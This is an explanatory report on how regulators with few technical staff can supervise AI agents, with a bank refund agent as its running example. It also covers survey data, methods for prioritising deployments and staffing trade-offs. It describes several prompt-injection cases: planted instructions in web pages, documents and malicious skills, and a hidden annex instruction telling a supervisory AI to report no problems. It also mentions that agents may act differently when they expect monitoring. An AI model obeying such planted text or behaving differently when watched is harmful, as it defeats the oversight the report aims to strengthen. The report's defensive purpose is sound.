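# How regulators with few technical staff can oversee AI agents

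## What AI agents do and what a small regulator cannot check

An AI agent is a software system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as browsers, databases or payment systems, with little human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how European law deals with agents, describes how companies use them to write software, run parts of their business and handle everyday errands. Public agencies such as central banks and data protection offices supervise this use. Many of them are small regulators, which have legal powers over the organisations that use agents but few staff who could test an AI system. A small regulator can learn a good deal about an agent from paperwork, but it cannot learn some things without specialists. It needs some idea of how an agent works to tell which things those are.

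Older automated software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An official could, in principle, read the rules of an old refund program and work out what it would do with any request. An agent instead uses a probabilistic model, trained on data, to generate its steps afresh in each case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives this as the reason an agent's behaviour is harder to predict.

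### How an agent issues a refund

Suppose a customer writes to a bank that a shop has charged them twice for the same purchase, and the bank uses an agent to handle such messages. The agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the model proposes an action, while the harness holds the tools and login credentials and controls whether the action runs.

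The harness sends the model the customer's message and the bank's standing instructions. The model then requests an account lookup. The harness runs that query with the bank's credentials and returns a list of recent transactions. The list includes two identical charges, so the model proposes a refund amount. The harness either passes the refund order to the payment system or holds it until an employee approves it. Once the payment system confirms the refund, the model drafts a reply to the customer.

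*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "agentic loop" for this cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. Its glossary also defines "action space" as everything an agent can reach, and "autonomy" as how far it acts without human intervention. Both depend heavily on the bank's choices. For example, the bank might let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 alone and require an employee's approval for larger ones. A fixed bound of this kind is a permission limit. Removing it would make the possible loss far larger, even though the model would be the same.

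### Where the refund can go wrong

The plan itself may be mistaken. The model might read a pending charge and its final booking as two payments, and refund money that the shop never took. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A second trial with better models and a supervising agent went much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. Newer models are considerably more capable, so these particular mistakes matter less than the system's failure to repeat its success in a different office. Good results in a bank's pilot branch likewise may not carry over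 to its other branches.

Excessive permissions are a separate fault. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a model may do well on a benchmark while the harness around it grants credentials too broadly. If the refund agent's login opens every account in the bank, an error in an account number exposes another customer's finances. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the views of governance practitioners, adds that a failing agent with "write access", the power to change records as well as read them, can do harm that nobody can undo. Safin and Balta (2026) conclude in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that the more independently an agent works, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its powers must be limited to what the model can handle reliably alone.

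Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as an attack that arises when a system does not clearly separate trusted internal instructions from untrusted outside data. The model receives both the bank's instructions and a customer's attachment as text, so an attacker can place wording in a message, document or web page that the model treats as an instruction. The agent then acts for the attacker with the bank's credentials. A bank that planned well may still lose money this way, although a tight limit on the agent's permissions caps the loss.

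### Who knows what

The provider is the company that builds and supplies the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, in this case the bank. Often a separate software firm builds the agent around the provider's model. The affected person is the customer waiting for the money.

The provider and the bank each know different things about the agent. The provider knows how it trained the model, what its internal tests found and which weaknesses it has not fixed. It does not know what the bank has connected the model to, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when the model is used with a particular set of tools. The bank knows its own instructions, permissions and complaints, and it should have the action log, which records what the agent did, when, with which tool and on whose authority. But it cannot look inside the model.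 Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. Firms that make the tools an agent uses may fall outside the legal categories, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

Published information fills little of the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and third-party testing was rarer still. The index covers only what companies make public, so some of the missing tests may well exist. But the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Unlike a researcher, a bank supervisor can compel an answer, at least from the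 bank.

That is one reason regulators want the deployer, not the model's vendor, to be responsible, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. The practitioners in the same study objected that deployers struggle to have a person monitor every agent and every decision. Both points seem right. The bank is the party the regulator can reach, but it will sometimes have to answer for behaviour it could not have examined.

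The customer usually knows the least about what an agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes that an agent may summarize a case correctly while the person who needs to dispute it cannot access the underlying record. A strong law does not automatically fix this. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes a "last-mile governance gap" between what national institutions have on paper and what a household can understand or enforce. Its example is a home in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law, but a domestic worker there may not know that the living-room camera streams to someone's phone, and could not name an authority to complain to. The paper's evidence concerns smart-home devices, but a bank customer who does not know that an agent refused the refund is in much the same position.

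### Four kinds of capacity

When people say that a regulator lacks capacity, they may mean that it lacks legal authority, information, expertise or leverage. Legal authority is the power to demand documents, enter premises, order changes and impose fines. Information is knowledge of who runs which agents and what those agents have done. Expertise is the ability to test a model or judge someone else's test. Leverage is anything that gives a firm a reason to cooperate, such as a licence it needs or a market it does not want to lose.

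In practice, legal authority, information and expertise do not always go together. Under the AI Act and the older market surveillance rules, European authorities can demand documentation and datasets, inspect without notice and, under certain conditions, read source code. Their information is weaker, because the Act relies largely on reports that firms file before a product goes on sale, and such reports can miss what an agent later does in use. They are also short of expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues count 125 people at the EU's AI Office in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and operations staff. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, has the expertise but no legal authority. It had 30 people working almost entirely on one family of agent risks, and offered research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, against $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical posts at the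 AI Office. If the AI Office struggles to hire at its salaries, a data protection office in a low-income country will struggle even more to build a testing laboratory.

Leverage varies with the firm on the other side of the table. A central bank that can withdraw a banking licence has a great deal of it over the bank, and perhaps none over a model provider on another continent. So it makes sense to ask which supervisory questions the agency can settle through the bank alone. For the refund agent the list might look like this:

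| Question | Where the answer comes from | Model expertise needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts and payment functions can the agent reach? | The bank's access settings | No |
| Did an employee approve refunds above the limit? | Action log and approval records | No |
| Can customers contest a refusal, and does anyone reply? | Complaint files | No |
| Can staff stop the agent? | A demonstration during an inspection | No |
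| How often does the agent obey instructions hidden in a document? | Repeated, purpose-built tests | Yes |
| Has a new version of the model changed the agent's behaviour? | The same tests before and after the update | Yes |
| Do the provider's safety tests support its claims? | A specialist's reading of the test design | Yes |

The checks in the first four rows require a lawyer's letter, an inspector and time to read spreadsheets. They also depend on the records existing, which is far from certain. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a usage cap.

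The two groups also overlap somewhat. Singapore's state-backed AI safety institute published a joint test with its Korean counterpart alongside its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (Singapore AISI, 2026). The two institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks, some in customer service, and found that an agent could complete the task and still mishandle sensitive data. A supervisor who checked only whether refunds were correct would have passed such an agent. A good action log might reveal a leak afterwards, but estimating how often leaks will happen requires a test. The test must be designed carefully because agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring, as they did in research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues.

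### What Nigerian lawyers said

Many people close to the problem would not accept that a regulator can do so much without technical knowledge. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand", says a lawyer quoted in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, a case study of Nigeria (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026).

Between February and June 2024, the study's researchers posted an open invitation in a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had joined the Nigerian Bar between 2005 and 2007, and 27 answered. The researchers call this stage semi-structured interviews, though participants filled in an online form of mostly open questions. In December 2024 the researchers added a focus group of seven lawyers, whom they approached at a professional conference and chose for their experience in finance, insurance, fintech and multinational companies. They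 then coded the answers for recurring themes.

Respondents to the form worried about biased systems, data breaches, job losses and weak enforcement, and several thought that regulators and fellow professionals did not know Nigeria's data protection rules well. In the focus group, one participant's fintech company depended heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. Another participant worked for a multinational that used its parent company's policy without adjusting it for Nigeria. The seven participants rated their own knowledge of AI from 4 to 9. They wanted human oversight of important decisions and rules that fit local conditions, and one proposed mandatory transparency reports. Both groups were cautiously hopeful about AI, provided that enforceable law came with it.

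Interviews and focus groups are good at showing which concerns exist in a profession, how its members reason, and what happens inside firms that publish nothing. A supervisor could, for example, follow up on the fintech company without a policy. Group discussions also let participants challenge one another, though a confident speaker can sway the others. Neither method shows how common a view is, and fewer than 7% of those invited replied, presumably those most interested in the subject. A written form doesn't allow follow-up questions. The individual quotations also need some care, because the paper attributes a remark about fraud-detection tools to one participant in its text and to another in its summary table.

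The larger problem is that the study did not sample regulators as a group. Its finding that regulators do not understand AI is the opinion of lawyers, which may be accurate but does not measure what regulators know. Staff lists, budgets and enforcement files would be better evidence. Okoro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample lacks policymakers, technologists and civil society. They also asked about AI in general, and did so when agents were only beginning to spread.

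The paper's background section contains two cases that fit the lawyer's maxim poorly. In 2024 Nigeria's data protection agency fined a large commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars for breaches of privacy law. In Kenya the High Court suspended Huduma Namba, a biometric identity scheme, over privacy violations and the risk of discrimination against some tribal groups. Neither case involved an AI agent or depended on the inner workings of a model. The authorities needed a legal duty, evidence of a breach and the power to act on it. The maxim holds for the last three rows of the table above, but much less for the first four.

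### How far the "Global South" differs

Okoro and colleagues suggest that their findings apply to developing countries generally. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report published by Fudan University in July, gives reasons for caution. It uses "Global South" for countries outside the core of AI production and rule-making, and compares them on technical infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulatory institutions. It then sorts them into four types based on these comparisons and each government's priorities. Development-first countries treat AI mainly as a way to improve farming, health care and public services. Rule-balancing countries, mostly in South-East Asia, rely on non-binding regional guidelines. Sovereignty-shaping countries have enough market, capital or diplomatic weight to pursue their own rules. External-embedding countries mostly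 adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies.

| Type in Cai and Guan | Country | Government AI readiness rank (of 195) | Population online | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria | 70 | 41% | 28 |
| Development-first | Rwanda | 74 | 32% | 3 |
| Rule-balancing | Malaysia | 38 | 98% | 115 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India | 27 | 65% | 296 |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Egypt | 52 | 75% | 13 |
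| Sovereignty-shaping | Mexico | 77 | 83% | 65 |
| External-embedding | Uruguay | 55 | 92% | 10 |
| External-embedding | Cambodia | 118 | 68% | 10 |

Countries differ widely, and in more than one respect. Egypt has a perfect score for AI policy in the readiness index compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights, but ranks 86th for innovation. Mexico has a large market and a fair number of data centres. Its senators have introduced more than 60 AI bills since 2018 without producing a dedicated law, although its banking and privacy authorities may still be able to act under existing statutes. Singapore ranks 7th for readiness and has about 110 AI researchers per 100,000 people, and its main constraint is a small home market. In Cambodia, Chinese and Japanese firms supply most of the AI in use, and Cai and Guan conclude that this leaves regulators very little they can enforce. More training for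 officials would not fix this lack of leverage.

The four types are rougher than they look. Cai and Guan see a pronounced gap in readiness between the two stronger types and the two weaker ones, yet in their figures Uruguay, from the weakest group, ranks above Mexico and South Africa, and Mexico also ranks below Nigeria. They acknowledge that their study covers about 22 of more than 150 economies, mixes data from different years, and relies on estimates for the data centres. For a small regulator, the main omission is that the five dimensions describe countries and don't cover whether a particular agency can obtain a bank's action logs or has anyone free to read them.

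## Finding the agents in use and dividing a small staff's time

A regulator can ask for an agent's action log only if it knows that the agent exists, and sometimes even the firm does not know. South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, says that software a firm buys may contain AI functions and that employees may take up AI tools outside any formal process. It wants firms to keep an inventory that covers both. The FSCA made these points in its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities. A briefing by the law firm Skadden, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), also advises financial institutions to keep a central inventory. A regulator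 can ask for a copy of a firm's inventory, but if the firm has none, the regulator has to build the list itself.

### Building the list

A survey is the cheapest way to reach every firm at once. But firms can ignore a voluntary survey, and those that answer may differ from those that don't.

A question on the licence-renewal form avoids this, because a firm that wants to keep its licence has to return the form. Firms use the word "agent" for anything from a chatbot to a system that pays invoices, so it is better to describe the behaviour and ask, "Does any software that relies on an AI model send messages, change records or move money without an employee carrying out each step?" Where licences run for years, the question belongs on an annual return.

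A formal information request uses the regulator's legal power to demand documents. It takes far more work for both the regulator and the firm, so it suits the firms that answered yes and a few whose answer of no seems likely to be wrong.

Complaints can reveal agents that firms did not report. Customers rarely know that an agent handled their case, but a complaint officer can look for signs, such as refusals that arrive within seconds or identical wording in dozens of letters.

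Complaints also give a rough idea of how complete the list is. Suppose renewal forms reveal 60 customer-facing agents, and complaint files separately reveal 20, 15 of which are already on the list. The forms caught three quarters of the agents found through complaints, which suggests a true total of about 80. This estimate assumes that agents drawing complaints are as likely as others to appear on a form, which is doubtful, and it leaves out agents that customers never deal with. Still, it can distinguish a nearly complete list from one that is missing half the agents.

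### Eight questions for each agent

Once a firm has said yes, eight questions cover most of what a supervisor needs to know at the start.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| What does the agent do, and how many people did it affect last month? | Monthly case counts |
| Which tools, accounts and records can it reach, and which can it change? | Access settings |
| What are its permission limits? | Current limits on amounts, volumes and recipients |
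| Which model and version does it use, and who supplied the model and built the agent? | Contracts and the latest update notice |
| Which actions need human approval, and how often did staff refuse? | Approval records |
| What does the action log record, and how long does the firm keep it? | A sample of log entries |
| Who can stop the agent, and how would the work continue? | The shutdown procedure and the date of the last drill |
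| What has gone wrong so far, and how can a customer contest a result? | Internal incident list and complaint figures |

The refusal count helps show whether employees actually review what an agent proposes. If they approved all 9,000 refunds that an agent proposed last month, either the agent is very good or they aren't reading the proposals. The answers about models become more useful when the regulator compares them across banks, because only the regulator can see that most of a bank's competitors use the same model it does.

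### What South Africa's regulators asked

The FSCA and the Prudential Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, ran the kind of survey many small regulators would start with. *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (Hlophe and Mabetha, 2025) reports the results. The survey was voluntary and ran from 21 October 2024 until December. Of about 2,100 respondents, 220 (10.6%) used some kind of AI.

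| Segment | Responses | Share using AI | Size of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 21 | 52% | 67 banks |
| Payments, including fintechs | 54 | 50% | About 27 major payment institutions and over 200 fintechs |
| Pension funds | 22 | 14% | Over 5,000 |
| Investments | 1,107 | 11% | Not given |
| Insurance, including brokers | 744 | 8% | 158 registered insurers; brokers not given |
| Non-bank lenders | 102 | 8% | About 315 lenders |

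About 2,100 responses is a lot for a voluntary survey, but nine in ten came from investment and insurance businesses, so the 10.6% mostly describes them. The pension figure amounts to three funds. If each bank response came from a different bank, 46 of the 67 banks did not answer, and the true share of banks using AI could be anywhere from 16%, if none of those 46 used it, to 85%, if all of them did.

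Small numbers like these are easy to misreport. Only 11 of the responding banks used AI, and 45% of those, or five banks, planned to invest more than R30 million in 2024. Hlophe and Mabetha apply the 45% to 21 banks in their text, although their chart gives the base as 11. The news site iAfrica then reported that over 45% of the banks surveyed had spent R30 million or more. The five banks were 24% of the 21, and they had reported only that they planned to invest.

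The text and charts also disagree on the share of institutions that use no method to explain their models' outputs, which is 21% in the text and 34% in the chart. The chart is more likely to be right, because its separate figures for insurers and investment firms already add up to about 65 of the 220 users, or 30%. The regulators' press release, *Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority release report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also describes "a steady increase in AI usage", which a first survey cannot establish.

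Hlophe and Mabetha acknowledge most of the survey's weaknesses, including self-reported data, uneven response rates and a short window for replies, but they say less about what the regulators did not ask. *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector Survey Questions* (2025) lists all 24 questions, most of them about budgets, business areas, expected benefits, perceived risks and internal governance. None covers whether a system can act alone, what it can reach, which limits apply to it, who approves its actions or whether it keeps a log. Firms rated "third-party dependencies" as a risk from 1 to 5 but did not have to name the third party, so the regulators could learn that banks worried about relying on a provider, but not whether they all relied on the same one. A firm might have happened to mention an agent when answering one of the two open questions that asked for an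 example of AI use.

Few firms had agents to report in late 2024, so the omission is understandable. The regulators' promise of confidentiality is a more lasting difficulty, and they published only grouped results. The promise probably made the answers franker, but it also makes it awkward to use them to pick firms to inspect. An agency that wants both frank answers and a list of firms to inspect could keep its opinion survey confidential and ask the eight factual questions in a separate, compulsory return.

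New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA) took a narrower approach. According to its *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, it surveyed a small sample of its firms, concentrating on larger ones, to get a preliminary view. This method is quick and cheap, but it misses small firms, where an off-the-shelf agent may run with nobody in charge of it.

In its response, the FSCA objects more broadly to focusing on agents. It argues that older machine learning, used for credit scoring and fraud detection, still dominates in South Africa, and that firms may feel pressure to govern agents before they have the basics right. That is a good reason to ask only a few questions about agents, but a weaker reason to ask none, because a software update can turn a chatbot into an agent between one survey and the next.

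### Ranking the deployments

Once it has a list, the regulator has to decide where to look first, and it will find little official help. The FSCA says it regulates thousands of firms with a small team, and complains that the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft offered such an agency "no guidance on how to prioritise". The board published its final version in October 2026. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) again describes the 12 practices as help for financial institutions.

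A simple method is to score each deployment from 1 to 3 on four criteria and add the scores. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a small country would lower those based on numbers of people.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm to one person | Inconvenience | Loss of up to a month's income | Loss of home, health or livelihood |
| Reversibility | The firm can undo it within a day | Undoing it takes weeks | Nobody can undo it |
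| People exposed each month | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Dependence on one provider | The firm has tested a substitute | A substitute would take weeks | No substitute, or most firms use the same model |

If a firm cannot answer a question, the regulator enters a 3. This gives firms a reason to find out.

Here are three invented deployments. In the first, a bank's agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and handles 150,000 customers a month. In the second, a pension administrator's agent serves 30,000 people, changing the bank accounts that receive their pensions and releasing lump sums. In the third, a mobile-money company with two million users has an agent that freezes accounts suspected of fraud, and most of the company's competitors rely on the same model.

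| Deployment | Harm | Reversibility | People | Provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Pension agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Account-freezing agent | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The pension agent should come first despite the tie. A retired person whose lump sum has gone to a thief may never see it again, while the mobile-money company can unfreeze an account and apologise. The total score doesn't reflect this difference, so the method needs an extra rule that puts any deployment scoring 3 for both harm and reversibility at the top, whatever its total. Otherwise, an agent that could make 500 people lose their homes might rank too low because its total is only 8.

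The two agents also need different checks. For the pension agent, a specialist should test whether a forged letter can cause it to redirect a payment. For the account-freezing agent, it may be more urgent to check that customers can reach someone with the power to unfreeze an account, and any inspector can do that check.

The refund agent ranks low largely because of its $50 limit. Without the limit, a single error could leave a small trader's account empty for weeks, and the agent's total would rise to 9. A firm can therefore move down the list by tightening a permission limit, which requires no work from the regulator.

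When many firms depend on one AI provider, a withdrawn model or faulty update gives them all the same problem at once, even though the dependence does no harm on an ordinary day. South African regulators are asking whether financial firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*). Shared technology can also save the regulator work. If ten banks buy the same agent from one vendor, one full review can cover the common design, leaving only each bank's settings to check.

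These scores are useful for little beyond sorting. A total of 10 does not mean twice the danger of a 5, and firms supply most of the numbers themselves.

### What 8,000 hours can buy

A small team of specialists can examine only a few deployments a year. Suppose a regulator has five specialists who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 8,000 hours in all. Half of that goes to complaints, incidents, training and advice to colleagues, leaving 4,000 hours for reviews. If a full review, including repeated tests of the agent, takes 200 hours, the team can complete 20 a year. With 120 deployments on its list, it would review each one once every six years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model several times between reviews.

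Now suppose the team first spends ten hours on each deployment, reading the answers to the eight questions and the attached evidence. Checking all 120 takes 1,200 hours. The remaining 2,800 hours are enough for 14 full reviews, six fewer than without the checks.

The trade is worthwhile only if the document checks are good enough at picking out faulty deployments. Suppose 24 of the 120 deployments have a serious fault, and a full review always finds it. Full reviews of 20 deployments chosen at random would find four of the faulty ones on average. Now suppose the checks flag 18 of the 24 faulty deployments, along with 12 sound ones. If the team draws its 14 reviews from those 30, it will find about eight faulty deployments, twice as many. If the checks are no better than chance, the 14 reviews will find only about three, and the regulator would have done better to skip the checks and do all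 20 reviews.

Longer checks have to be much more accurate to earn their keep:

| Hours per check | Hours for 120 checks | Full reviews left | Share of reviews that must find a fault to match random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 600 | 17 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 14 | 29% |
| 20 | 2,400 | 8 | 50% |

Full reviews should go first to deployments where the ranking shows that a fault would do the most damage and the checks show that one is likely.

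Lawyers and ordinary inspectors could do the checks instead of specialists. The specialists would then keep their 4,000 hours, and 20 reviews from the flagged group would find about 12 faults, three times as many as random selection. The inspectors' 1,200 hours would have to be taken from other work, but most agencies will find it easier to spare an inspector than to hire a sixth specialist.

Six faulty deployments still pass the checks in this example. Their faults are likely to be ones that only testing reveals, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. The team should therefore reserve two or three full reviews for highly ranked deployments whose paperwork looked fine.

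### Borrowing expertise without being captured

Five specialists is more than many agencies have. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a report from the financial data company S&P Global, cite a 2025 study of 148 financial supervisors around the world. Of these, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation, and 54% said they could not adequately assess AI tools and models. A lack of money only partly explains this. Malinga (2026), in *FSCA builds AI guardrails as digital regulation expands*, reports that the FSCA had revenue of R1.235 billion and a surplus of R119 million in the year to March 2026, but the agency still describes its team as small.

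An agency that cannot hire enough people can borrow them, but the people who understand AI agents often work for the firms it supervises. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns of regulatory capture, in which private interests steer public decisions towards their own ends. The influence can be material, such as the prospect of a well-paid job, or cultural, when officials come to see industry staff as colleagues and defer to them. Information capture occurs when firms overwhelm a regulator with complex material, or show it only the evidence that suits them, and the regulator has no other source. Von Knebel argues that scarce resources make all of this worse, because an understaffed agency has to rely more on whoever offers help.

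The costs and speeds below are rough estimates. The capture ratings extend von Knebel's reasoning to shared units, regional networks and AI tools, which the brief does not discuss.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment from a firm | One salary, often with a top-up | Months | High |
| University partnership | A grant and some staff time | Up to a year | Medium, depending on who funds the laboratory |
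| Unit shared by national agencies | Several salaries, split between agencies | A year or more if the law must change | Lower, though lobbyists have a single target |
| Regional network | A small contribution per country | Years | Low to medium, depending on who pays |
| AI tools for the regulator's own work | Licence fees and checking time | Weeks for simple tools, years for complex ones | Medium, through dependence on a provider |

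**Secondment**, in which an expert works for the regulator for a fixed period and then returns to their employer, is the quickest way to get someone who has built an agent. The evidence on capture, where regulators come to favour the industry they oversee, is mixed. Von Knebel cites research finding that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office. Other studies found that firms often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness signals competence. Cooling-off periods, which bar people from joining industry for a time after they leave, reduce the temptation to favour future employers but also put off good candidates.

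A small regulator can avoid some of the problem by borrowing staff from another regulator or from a firm outside its sector. A secondee from a bank should not review that bank or its competitors, and should leave written test procedures for the next person. Without them, the agency will need another secondee the following year. Von Knebel argues more generally that temporary help can deepen dependence if the agency doesn't retain what it learns.

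**Universities** offer more independence, though academics may have industry funding, which the regulator should require them to disclose. Universities work best on clearly defined problems. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, worked with the University of Trento on a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. Fernández and colleagues report that analysis time fell from four hours to ten minutes. A university could similarly build a standard test for hidden instructions, and the regulator could then run it on many agents. Universities are less suited to urgent cases, and the regulator needs a legal basis before it shares confidential files with them.

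An expert panel is cheaper still and easy to set up, but much depends on who its members are. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members, and critics accused it of dropping firm prohibitions to suit industry. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision and with looser rules, also teach officials a lot. But von Knebel puts their cost at around six figures or more per programme, and they need technical staff that a small regulator lacks.

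**A shared national unit** would let specialists serving several agencies check each other's work and keep a common set of tests. If a central bank, a data protection office and a telecoms regulator each hire one specialist instead, each specialist works alone, and the agency loses that person's knowledge when they leave. The agencies sharing a unit would have to agree on whose cases come first, and bank secrecy or privacy law may prevent them from sharing files. A joint survey, like the one South Africa's two financial regulators ran, is a modest way to start. For Latin America, Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) recommends national AI safety units to oversee high-risk systems.

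The same commentary proposes a regional network, modelled on the Pan American Health Organization, to share technical capacity and bring countries' rules closer together. It would help most where one vendor sells the same agent in a dozen countries, since each regulator would otherwise have to repeat the same review. The network is still only a proposal, and governments may need years to agree on its funding and membership. It also couldn't inspect or fine a bank, so each country would still need officials who can act on the network's findings. A few agencies could start smaller by agreeing over email to exchange question lists and review reports.

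### The regulator's own AI tools

AI tools might let the same staff do more, and some regulators in Africa and Asia already use them. Cenfri's *Regulating with AI* (2026), written for African financial regulators, reports that the Bank of Namibia uses AI to forecast bad loans, the Reserve Bank of India to look for accounts that criminals use to move money, and the Bank of Thailand to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings. Cenfri suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing documents, and moving to supervision once the agency has clean data, a legal mandate and technical staff who can judge what a supplier delivers. The last condition is hard for a small regulator to meet because it has few technical staff.

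allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that Kenya's central bank is exploring agents in areas such as payments, along with more than 300 AI applications to improve efficiency. Its research director, Robert Mudida, said in November 2026 that the bank was "going slowly" with agents and would keep human oversight of decisions. Most of this work concerns the bank's own operations and economic forecasting. Staff may understand agents better after running a few, but the programme does not yet show that AI can supervise other people's agents.

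The reported savings vary a lot. Cenfri cites a British government tool that could save 150 hours on a single public consultation, which is less time than one full review takes in the invented budget above. A central bank interviewed by Fernández and colleagues said that an agent had cut its risk reviews from a week to less than a day and could pick up issues that human reviewers might miss. This is the bank's own account. One of the organisations behind the report also runs a digital platform for governments, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

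If a tool cut the ten-hour document check to six hours, including the time an official needs to verify the result, the regulator would save 480 hours a year, enough time for more than two full reviews. But the tool would be reading documents written by the firms under supervision, and one of them could hide an instruction in an annex telling the model to report no problems. The regulator would also have a reason not to upset the company that provides the model. An official should therefore compare a sample of files with the tool's summaries, and the regulator should remain able to do the checks without it.

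## Issuing advisories and borrowed guidance

A regulator can warn people about agents it has found but cannot test. An advisory is a public warning or recommendation that creates no new legal duty by itself. One official can write an advisory in a day or two, often based on another country's text, and publish it without waiting for parliament.

Speed matters because the dangers of a popular agent can change within weeks, faster than any legislature works. OpenClaw, free software released in November 2025, lets anyone run an agent that reads files, answers messages and does errands through apps such as WhatsApp. Users extend it with "skills", files of instructions that strangers upload to public marketplaces. *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), cites a security firm that found 341 malicious skills on one marketplace by 1 February 2026 and 824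 by 16 February.

### What an advisory changes in law

Many laws require "appropriate" or "reasonable" security without saying what that means. Mozambique's draft data protection law is one example, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's monthly bulletin, *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026). Suppose a bank under such a law lets an agent open every customer record, and an attacker uses the agent to steal them. The regulator has to show that the bank's security was inappropriate. This is easier if the regulator had already published an advisory recommending that agents get only the access they need, because the bank then had notice of both the risk and the precaution. The bank can still argue that it took an equally good precaution. The advisory is evidence of what a careful firm would have done, and courts in different countries will give it different weight.

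A regulator can sometimes issue a fine under a general duty. The same bulletin reports that in March 2026 Britain's data protection regulator fined Police Scotland £66,000 after the force extracted the entire contents of a complainant's phone. The regulator found, among other things, that the force lacked appropriate technical and organisational measures. The case did not involve an AI agent, and the regulator did not need a rule specific to phones.

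Whether a document called "guidelines" is binding depends on its wording and on the statute behind it. The Central Bank of Nigeria, for example, regulates "agent banking", in which third parties such as shopkeepers serve customers on a bank's behalf, and issued "guidelines" for it in 2013. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes Singapore's AI frameworks as non-binding, but the frameworks it lists include proposed guidelines that set out regulatory expectations for financial institutions. A bank has more reason to follow these than a general guide for companies, because they come from its own supervisor. Regulators should therefore state at the top of an advisory whether it interprets an existing duty or only makes a recommendation.

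A firm that ignores a recommendation does not break the law unless some other duty applies. Publishing a recommendation also doesn't show the regulator whether anyone followed it.

### Four warnings compared

Agencies in Nigeria, Thailand and Singapore have issued quite different warnings. The four warnings below all come from Africa and Asia, so they don't show what Latin American agencies have done.

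| Warning | Basis | Example of its advice | Timing | Follow-up mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's technology agency, on ChatGPT | Seven flaws in OpenAI's models | Turn off browsing for untrusted websites | Notice on a Sunday, second statement on Monday | None |
| Nigerian central bank officials, on banks' agents | Conference remarks | Give AI no more access than the bank can safely manage | 18 November 2026 | None |
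| ThaiCERT, on OpenClaw | A news article about a Chinese warning | Keep management ports off the public internet | 16 March 2026 | None |
| Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, on OpenClaw | IMDA's case study | Move the action log out of the default temporary folder | 28 May 2026 | None |

The first warning came from the National Information Technology Development Agency. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that the agency's computer emergency team said attackers could use web pages for prompt injection and plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that would affect later conversations. Users did not have to click on anything. An office manager can follow the team's advice to limit browsing and switch on memory only when necessary. But the team also told organisations to keep the GPT-4 and GPT-5 models updated. Customers cannot patch those models because OpenAI runs them on its own servers. They can only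 switch to a newer version. An agency should check who can carry out a recommendation before publishing it.

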